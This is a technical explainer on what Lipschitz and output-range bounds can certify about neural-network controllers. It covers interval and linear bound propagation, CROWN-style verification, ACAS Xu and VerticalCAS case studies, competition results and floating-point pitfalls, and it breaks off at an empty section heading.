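# What Lipschitz and output-range bounds can and cannot certify about learned controllers

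## What Lipschitz bounds and output ranges state

Lipschitz bounds and output-range bounds are mathematical guarantees about a function. In control engineering, the function is often a learned controller, which is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained rather than hand-coded to choose the actions of a machine such as an aircraft or a robot arm. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the controller's output can change as its input changes, and an output-range bound limits which outputs can occur.

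Engineers can also test a controller by running it, but tests cover only the situations they try, and a controller that takes in positions and speeds can meet more situations than anyone can try. Neural network verification, which includes both bounds, aims to prove statements that hold for every input in a stated region. Such a proved statement, together with the assumptions it needs, is called a certificate.

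### Controllers, networks and loops

A controller is a function π that takes the measured state x of a system (positions, speeds, angles) and gives an action u = π(x), such as a torque or an instruction to a pilot. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation) to each number. Verification work mostly deals with the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and in each one the output is an affine function of the input (linear plus a constant).

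One such network is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The network f has one input, two neurons and one output. Below x = −1, both neurons and the output are zero. Between −1 and 0, only the first neuron is active, and the output rises as x + 1. From 0 upwards, both neurons are active, their x terms cancel, and the output stays at 1. The network could represent a valve controller that keeps the valve shut below −1, opens it steadily between −1 and 0, and keeps it fully open from 0 upwards.

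A network examined alone is in open loop. In use, its action changes the state, and the new state becomes its next input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, starts from a rule p that gives the plant's next state from its present state and the action. The plant is the physical system as its equations of motion describe it. Substituting the controller π into p gives the closed loop g(x) = p(x, π(x)), a single function from each state to the next.

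### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that inputs a distance d apart always give outputs at most L times d apart. It is global if this holds for all inputs, and local if it holds only within a stated region. For ReLU networks with one output, *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) equates the local constant in each linear region with the steepness there, and the global constant with the largest of these values. The valve function has slopes 0, 1 and 0, so its global constant is 1. Its output does not change on [0, 1], so the local constant there is 0.

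A Lipschitz constant L means little unless we know which distance it uses. Most of the theory uses Euclidean distance, but a controller's inputs may mix feet, radians and seconds, and changing the units changes L without changing how the controller behaves.

A network of useful size has too many regions to list. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network. The usual alternative is to compute an upper bound, and the one that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' constants. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor a, and the next by at most b, the two in sequence stretch them by at most ab. ReLU has constant 1. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector.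 The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound for the whole network.

For the valve function that product is 2, twice the true value. The first layer copies x into two neurons, which stretches distances by √2. The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, and its norm is √2 as well. But the first layer moves both neurons up together, and subtraction cancels exactly that kind of movement. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that each layer stretches most in the direction where the previous one did. (Semidefinite programs, which treat the layers jointly, give tighter estimates.)

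Sampling gives a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound. L is at least as large as the ratio of output change to input change for any two inputs, so the largest ratio in a sample can't exceed it. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses finite samples for the lower bound and the product of norms for the upper bound. Suppose someone measures the slope of the valve function at 1,000 random points between −1,000 and 1,000. Each point has one chance in 2,000 of landing on the ramp, so the probability that every measured slope is 0 is about 0.6. The estimate of L is then 0, even though the valve goes from shut to open within one unit. Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER, which fits a probability distribution to sampled slopes and extrapolates to the maximum. This gives a better estimate, but it can't be used as a certificate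 because it can still fall below the true constant.

A proof also needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that power iteration, the standard way to approximate this norm, approaches it from below. Gram iteration provides the needed upper bound because it approaches the norm from above.

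### From a Lipschitz constant to an output range

If f has Lipschitz constant L, any input within a radius r of a centre c has an output within L·r of f(c). This gives an output range of f(c) ± L·r.

The interval [0, 1] has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, and f(0.5) = 1. The product bound L = 2 gives an output range of [0, 2], and the true global constant L = 1 gives [0.5, 1.5]. The local constant 0 gives exactly 1, which is the actual value of f on the interval. All three are valid bounds on the same function over the same inputs.

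When a network chooses among several options by scoring each one, Murray's check compares the winning score's lead over each rival with L times the radius, where L now limits how fast that lead can change. If every lead is larger than L times the radius, no input within the radius can change the choice.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is another way to get an output range, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. It starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives the arithmetic, with each interval written as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends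 of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

For the valve function on [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives the first neuron the range [1, 2] and the second the range [0, 1]. ReLU changes neither. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [0, 2], since the lowest difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. The function's only output is 1, but the computed range is wider because interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on the same x. An output of 0 would require the first neuron to take its value at x = 0 while the second takes its value at x = 1. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example of this dependency problem: for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1].

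The method's advantage is that it needs little compute. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts it at about four runs of the network, however many inputs the network has. But the bounds tend to loosen with depth, because each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the layer before. Choosing better weights cannot always fix this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot verify.

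Two refinements recover much of the precision lost with plain intervals. Linear bound propagation uses linear formulas in x instead of intervals. For the valve function on [0, 1], the x terms cancel and the result is exactly 1. Branch and bound splits the input region into pieces and bounds each one separately. Splitting [0, 1] in half narrows the plain interval bound to [0.5, 1.5].

### Why a loose bound is still true

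An over-approximation is a computed range that contains every output the controller can produce, and possibly others. The closer it is to the true range, the tighter it is. If every output in the computed range is acceptable, every output the controller can produce is too, so a loose range cannot lead to a proof of a false property. It can prevent a true property from being proved, because it may include unacceptable outputs that the controller never produces.

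Suppose the valve must be at least 0.4 open for every x in [0, 1]. The output range [0.5, 1.5] proves that it is, but the looser range [0, 2] leaves the answer "unknown" because it includes values below 0.4, which the network may never produce. The looser range also gives "unknown" for the requirement that the valve be at least 1.5 open, even though a single run at x = 0.5 shows that the network violates it. Someone who has only the looser range cannot tell that the first requirement holds and the second fails.

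Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two standard terms. A verification method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or produces a real counterexample, an input on which the network violates it. Li and colleagues note that the search normally runs within a preset time limit, and even a method that is complete in theory ends without a verdict if it reaches that limit first.

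### Reachable sets

In a closed loop, the same calculation repeats at each time step. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time if it starts anywhere in a given initial set. Bounding g over the initial set gives a set that contains every state reachable after one step. Bounding g over that new set gives one that contains every state reachable after two steps, and so on.

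Any overestimate of the reachable set at one step becomes part of the starting set for the next. These errors can compound quickly. If g has Lipschitz constant 1.1, the bound on the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of about 117 in fifty steps, whether or not the trajectories themselves drift apart. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of an annual comparison of verification tools, describes a spacecraft-docking task in which simulated flights looked stable while the reachable set computed by one tool, CORA, grew uncontrollably. CORA returned "unknown", which is not evidence that the spacecraft is unsafe, though the simulations don't prove it safe either.

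### What a certificate depends on

A certificate for a controlled machine depends on the input region, the specification, the model of the plant, and whether the network in the analysis matches the code on the machine. In a cruise-control task from the same comparison, for example, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each has to keep a car at a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly slows.

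The proof starts from an input region. The car ahead begins at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the controlled car begins at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The proof does not cover a controlled car that begins at a speed of 31. This region is easy to write down. Camera images are harder because, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

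The specification is the precise property to prove. In the cruise-control task, the gap must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed for five seconds. This specification doesn't cover anything after those five seconds, or the car behind. People can also make mistakes when they write a property in a machine-readable format. In the common format, VNN-LIB, the user describes a violation, and the property holds if the solver finds none. For the valve, a violation is an X between 0 and 1 with a Y below 0.4. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that the first version of the format had no formal syntax and that different solvers adopted incompatible variants of it.

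The plant model describes the physics. For cruise control, it has three equations per car, for position, speed and acceleration, with a small term for air drag. It leaves out hills, wet roads and sensor errors. The model also includes timing. The controller in the task acts every 0.1 seconds and holds its command in between, but immrax, one of the four competing tools, can only treat the network as acting continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system. A certificate about a network in open loop needs no plant model, but it covers only the network's action. It can therefore rule out a command to accelerate, but not a collision.

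Almost all verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the code that runs it rounds. In real arithmetic, the valve function equals 1 at x = 16,777,216 (2^24). In single-precision arithmetic, x + 1 rounds back to x, so the subtraction gives 0 and the valve is shut. Szász and colleagues use this same sum to show that the precision of the arithmetic can change a result. The order of the additions can also change it, and on parallel hardware that order may vary from run to run.

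An input of 16 million is unrealistic for a valve, but large numbers can also arise inside a network. Murray took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, and had the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those Murray found an image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. In the unaltered networks, Murray found such failures only at distances of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a network trained in good faith, but it is a serious one if an adversary supplies the weights. A larger L would not help, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however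 close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately and adds it to the check.

### The eight cases

How useful these guarantees are depends on the system, and eight cases cover the variation. Aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons and five inputs each, offer the most favourable conditions for output ranges, because the engineers who designed the software also wrote down the properties it should have. Researchers have compared Lipschitz estimates most closely on fully connected networks of moderate size. Simulated vehicles add a closed loop, in which looseness in the bounds accumulates, and stabilising controllers need guarantees that hold without a time limit. An aircraft that taxis by camera receives an image instead of a measured state, which makes the input region hard to define. Researchers have also applied the methods to image classifiers, which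 control nothing but have millions of parameters or more. In transformers, the networks behind language models, the central operation is self-attention, which usually has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For large robot policies, engineers can leave the network unproved and certify a small guard between it and the motors.

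## Aircraft collision avoidance: output ranges of small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It selects one of five advisories based on the relative motion of its own aircraft and an intruder: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed the scores for these advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table in an early prototype.

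Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use, so there are 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50, and about 13,300 weights and biases. All 45 take up about 2.4 megabytes in single precision.

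These networks became the standard test for output-range methods because their inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "an intruder straight ahead and closing" as a range for each input.

### The first proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have and presents a program to check them. Property 3, for example, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. To prove this, it is enough to show that some other advisory always has a lower score, which means bounding the difference between two outputs.

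Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with linear constraints. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before ReLU and one for the value after, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then fixes the violations one at a time. If a neuron keeps needing fixes, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

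Reluplex proved most of the properties but found an input that violates property 8. This property requires the network to repeat the previous advisory or give the all-clear when the vertical separation is large and that advisory was weak left. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. A later program, Marabou, has since replaced Reluplex. It still has the simplex method at its core (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*).

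### Why exact answers are expensive

If the sign of every neuron's input is fixed within a region, a ReLU network is an affine function there, and a linear program can quickly find its output range. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative within the region doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

Most of those combinations of signs can't occur, because the network has only five inputs. The 50 neurons of one layer can cut a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and six such layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38, which is still far too many to list.

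Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that found solutions quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of those is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe SAT ReLU, a set of test problems made by turning such lists into networks. The following construction has the same number of neurons as theirs.

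Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "A or B or not C" becomes the neuron ReLU(C − A − B). For inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so for these inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Fractional inputs could also make it 1 when the clauses have no solution, so the second output sums ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) over all the variables, where each term is 0 if the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

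NP-completeness describes the worst case. In practice, verification time depends on how many neurons have an undecided sign, and tight bounds can keep that number small.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation now dominates this work. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced its best-known version, CROWN, in 2018. CROWN bounds each neuron between two linear functions, so that terms involving the same input can cancel.

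This is how linear bounds gave the exact answer 1 for the valve function, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), on [0, 1]. That case was easy because neither neuron's input is negative on that interval, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged.

An undecided neuron needs an approximation. Suppose its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On this range the graph of ReLU is a bent line that is flat up to zero and then rises. The smallest convex shape around it is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), known as the triangle relaxation. Its top edge gives an upper bound:

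ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The two lower edges of the triangle relaxation give the bounds ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. CROWN uses a single lower line, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

On the wider region [−2, 1], both neurons of the valve function are undecided. The first has an input in [−1, 2] and the second an input in [−2, 1]. Their upper lines are (2/3)(x + 2) and (1/3)(x + 2). For a lower bound on f, the method takes the lower line of the first neuron and subtracts the upper line of the second:

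f(x) ≥ α(x + 1) − (1/3)(x + 2)

CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here it gives α = 1, and the right-hand side falls to −1 at x = −2. With α = 1/3, the x terms cancel and the bound is −1/3 everywhere. Similarly, the usual rule gives an upper bound of 2, and a slope of 2/3 for the second neuron lowers it to 4/3. The true range is [0, 1].

α-CROWN optimises all of a network's slopes together by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point and the result is still sound.

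In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. For a lower bound, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the function depends only on the network's inputs. It then minimizes the function over the input box by setting each input to the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the high end if it is negative. To get l and u for the hidden neurons, CROWN treats each one in turn as the output.

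### Branch and bound

The optimised bound of −1/3 is too loose to prove that the valve command is never negative. Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting on the sign of an undecided neuron's input. The second neuron's input is x, so one branch has x ≥ 0 and the other x ≤ 0.

In the first branch, both neurons are active and the output is exactly 1. In the second branch, the second neuron is off and the output is ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 0. The first neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so its upper line is (1/2)(x + 2), which gives an upper bound of 1 at x = 0. Its lower line has slope 0 and gives a lower bound of 0. Together the two branches give the range [0, 1], which is exact.

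| Method on the region [−2, 1] | Range for f |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1, 2] |
| Linear bounds, usual slopes | [−1, 2] |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | [−1/3, 4/3] |
| Optimised slopes and one split | [0, 1] |

In this example, the split shortens the interval for x. In a real network, the condition "this neuron is off" cuts the input box at an angle, which bound propagation cannot use directly. Solving a linear program in every branch can account for the condition, but it is slow. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound as a penalty with an adjustable weight β.

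In the same branch, x ≤ 0, if the method keeps the old upper line (2/3)(x + 2) and still searches all of [−2, 1], the line reaches 2 at x = 1, a point that the split has ruled out. For β ≥ 0, the term −βx is never negative in this branch, so adding it to the upper line leaves a valid upper bound. With β = 2/3, the x terms cancel and the bound drops to 4/3, the height of the line at x = 0. Recomputing the neuron's range lowers the bound the rest of the way to 1. β-CROWN optimises the weights β together with the slopes α, and a graphics processor can handle many branches at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these steps.

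A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives only 32 boxes, so this is often the simpler choice for such networks. It is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers split on neurons instead.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove. Some of ReluSplitter's test cases start from ACAS Xu networks.

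### The yearly competition

Most of the evidence about which methods work comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. According to its website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and first ran in 2020. The organisers run every program themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each test instance has a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of instances may total at most six hours.

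A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two programs give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check whether the property fails.

In 2025 the competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. The ACAS Xu networks are near the small end, with 13,000 parameters each. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 of them and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

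In July 2026, three programs settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples:

| Program | Proofs (of 139) | Counterexamples (of 47) | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 |

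Problems that once took days, or never finished, now take less than two minutes each. Better hardware explains some of this, but SuperSimple's result shows how much branching contributes. This program searches for a counterexample and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so optimised linear bounds alone leave most of them unproved, even on networks this small.

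SobolBox got more answers right than SuperSimple, but it gives no certificates. It samples the network at well-spread points, improves the most extreme outputs by local search, and reports a property as true if the range it has found contains no violation. That range lies inside the true one, so SobolBox can miss a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", though they were correct on ACAS Xu.

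The 47 counterexamples are real inputs on which a network violates a property, but not all of them indicate design faults. Katz and colleagues originally checked some of properties 1 to 4 on fewer networks than the competition, which applies them to all 45.

Across the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Both programs rely on bound propagation with branch and bound, as did the best entries in 2025.

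### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid a collision. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but the network could satisfy it with a turn advisory that is too weak or comes too late. An analysis can determine whether the aircraft stay apart only if it includes their motion and the sequence of advisories.

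Bak and Tran carried out such an analysis for ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so that each cell has a single advisory, and worked backwards from collisions to see which earlier states could lead to them. They refined the grid whenever this failed to prove safety, and eventually found starting states from which the original system, without rounding, also ends in a collision. The assumptions rule out sensor noise and a manoeuvring intruder as causes of these collisions.

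VerticalCAS, a smaller relative of ACAS Xu, shows what current closed-loop tools can prove. Sasaki and colleagues include it in their 2026 comparison. It advises the pilot to change the climb rate rather than to turn. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The pilot then chooses one of the few accelerations that the advisory allows.

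In the test, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four speeds. The two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The specification requires an altitude gap of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps, for every acceleration the pilot may choose.

At each step, CROWN-Reach bounds the network's nine scores over the current reachable set and checks that one advisory wins throughout. If it does, the tool can apply that advisory to the whole set and move on to the next second. The pilot's freedom is harder to handle. With up to three choices a second, there can be as many as 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. The organisers therefore let tools fix the choice by a rule. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always takes the middle acceleration on the list. Under the "worst" rule, the pilot takes the one that brings the aircraft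 closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both and agreed on every verdict:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

JuliaReach ran only the middle rule and got the same results. Every run took less than half a second.

The refutations carry over to the full specification, because a pilot is allowed to follow either rule. The proofs don't carry over, because an acceleration that looks best for safety at one step can change the next advisory, so the "worst" rule need not produce the worst encounter. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tools have proved safety for a pilot who follows either rule throughout, but the specification requires safety for every allowed pilot behavior.

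Some of the refutations reveal little about the networks, because no controller could meet the specification in the rows with initial descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. The strongest acceleration on any list is a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and the pilot pulls up at that acceleration from the start. By the benchmark's equations, the gap after two seconds is 99.5 feet, which already violates the specification. At 28.5 feet per second, the gap drops below 100 feet from every starting altitude in the range.

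The row for 22.5 is more informative because the choice of advisory matters there. An immediate pull-up at a third of gravity would keep the gap above 105 feet. The ordinary climb advisories also allow a quarter of gravity, and a pilot who starts from 129 feet and pulls up that gently is within 98 feet of the intruder's altitude after three seconds, so the networks' choice of advisory allows too gentle a pull-up.

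Even these violations are not collisions. Sasaki and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as a vertical gap of less than 100 feet and a horizontal gap of less than 500 feet at the same time. The specification checks only the vertical gap, and after its ten one-second steps the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. A proof for those ten seconds therefore doesn't cover the moment the aircraft pass each other.

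### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Rounding errors in the verifier can also invalidate a proof. Verifiers compute bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so a computed lower bound may be slightly above zero when the true value is slightly below it. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up keeps the computed range valid but slows the verifier. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors.

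Rounding can also affect whether a counterexample is valid. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and other programs that claimed to have proved the same properties were marked wrong. Wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, while α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring.

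Such a tolerance changes the property being checked. A property can be true as written but false once its limits are relaxed by a millionth, so a proof and a counterexample can both be right. For 2026, the organisers required the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the required violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the program still gets its points, but the counterexample can't count against another program's proof. The organisers run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes the scores reproducible, but a borderline case could still give a different result on an aircraft's own computer.

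Ordinary programming mistakes cause more wrong answers than rounding does. In the regular track of 2026, the organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from the new program Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof looks wrong only if somebody finds an input that breaks the property. This is unlikely on many test sets, because their designers have removed the instances with easy counterexamples. On such a set, a program that always answered "proved" could score well.

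Test problems with known answers solve this. The 3-SAT networks described above come from 50 lists of clauses that have a solution and 50 that don't, so the organisers know every correct verdict. SoundnessBench instead uses networks built with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient-based searches are unlikely to find. In the 2025 edition, every instance had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and its own program was tested on it too.

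An easier check needs no special networks. The program ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it has computed. An output outside those bounds reveals a mistake, although passing the check doesn't show that the bounds are right.

The results would be more trustworthy if the verifier wrote out its proof in enough detail for a separate, simpler program to check, because the user would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require it. For now, the reasons to trust the 139 proofs about ACAS Xu are that several independently written programs agree and that no search has found a counterexample.

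## Fully connected networks: how tight Lipschitz estimates are

Each ACAS Xu proof covers one property on one input region, while a global Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for any change of input. The ACAS Xu networks are fully connected, meaning each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Methods for bounding such a network's Lipschitz constant range from a simple multiplication, which takes a fraction of a second, to exact searches that can run out of time on a network with 24 neurons.

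### The product of layer norms

The quickest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which Szegedy and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2013. It is valid for every ReLU network, but it grows exponentially with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses random networks with 128 neurons per layer and a spectral norm between 2 and 2.5 in every layer. The product bound was 67 for 5 layers, about 31 billion for 30 layers, and about 4 × 10^21 for 60 layers.

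The slopes that Xu and Sivaranjani measured at one input instead fell with depth, from 0.23 for 5 layers to 0.0015 for 30 and 0.000006 for 60. These networks may be much steeper at other inputs, but the product is probably still far too high. As in the valve function, the changes that reach a layer rarely lie along the direction it stretches most, and inactive neurons pass on little or nothing.

The product bound depends on how the network is written, too. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so the valve function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is the same function as

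10·ReLU(0.1x + 0.1) − ReLU(x)

The original network has a product bound of 2 and the rescaled one has a bound of 10.1, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1 for both. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that rescaling can make the bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

Rescaling can also lower the product bound. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three layers of width 100 on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its product bound was 26.78, and a 31-second search for a better scaling lowered it to 21.94. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. Rescaling doesn't improve the bound for the valve function, because no scaling brings its product bound below 2.

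### Why exact computation is slow

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

The network represents a connected graph, with one input for each edge and one neuron for each vertex. Each input feeds the two neurons at the ends of its edge, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. All biases are zero, and the network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs.

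The contributions of a line's two neurons cancel when both are active and are zero when neither is. The output therefore responds to a line's input only when exactly one of its neurons is active, and then the slope is 1 or −1. So the squared steepness in a region is the number of lines that join an active neuron to an inactive one. Every division of the points into active and inactive groups occurs for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest number of lines that any division can separate. Finding that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

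Exact methods can still handle small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, wrote the computation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables. Their method, LipMIP, gives each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, and encodes the calculation of both the output and the slope. A standard solver then searches for the steepest region, skipping groups of regions it can prove are less steep than the best found so far. LipMIP measures distance by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest of them), because linear constraints can express both. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints instead. It gives upper and lower bounds,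 and conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

Run times depend on more than the number of neurons. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, ran LipMIP on small networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. It took six seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, but reached its two-minute limit on one with three hidden layers of 8 each. On untrained networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, it finished within a minute.

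Virmaux and Scaman also proposed a compromise called SeqLip, which accounts for how neighbouring layers line up. It gave bounds up to eight times lower than their version of the product bound. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, both bounds were still extremely large, and Virmaux and Scaman could not tell whether the true constant was also large. SeqLip also slows down sharply as networks get wider. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, it took less than three seconds on networks of width 10 but exceeded a ten-minute limit at width 20.

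### LipSDP for one hidden layer

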